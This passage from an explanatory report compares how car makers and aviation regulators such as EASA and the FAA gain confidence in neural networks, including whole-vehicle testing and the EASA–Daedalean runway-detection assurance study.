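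Car developers also have a practical reason to rely on tests of the whole car, because nobody can yet state the full requirement for a large neural network that processes camera images, let alone prove that the network meets it. These tests cover the sensors, the brakes and the interaction between parts as well.

Aviation's approach helps engineers find some faults before anyone flies with them and identify which part to correct, but it limits the tasks networks can be used for. EASA and the FAA both begin with limited functions, and the ACAS X standards used tables even after researchers had shown that networks could replace them. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification, but neither car nor aircraft regulators have made proofs about networks compulsory.

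Aviation engineers' evidence for systems that use camera images is more like that of the driving companies. In 2020 EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean published a study on how to assure neural networks, using the example of a system that guides a landing by finding the runway in camera images. Much of the argument concerned whether the training and test images represented real operations, and how tightly statistical theory can bound the network's average error on new images.
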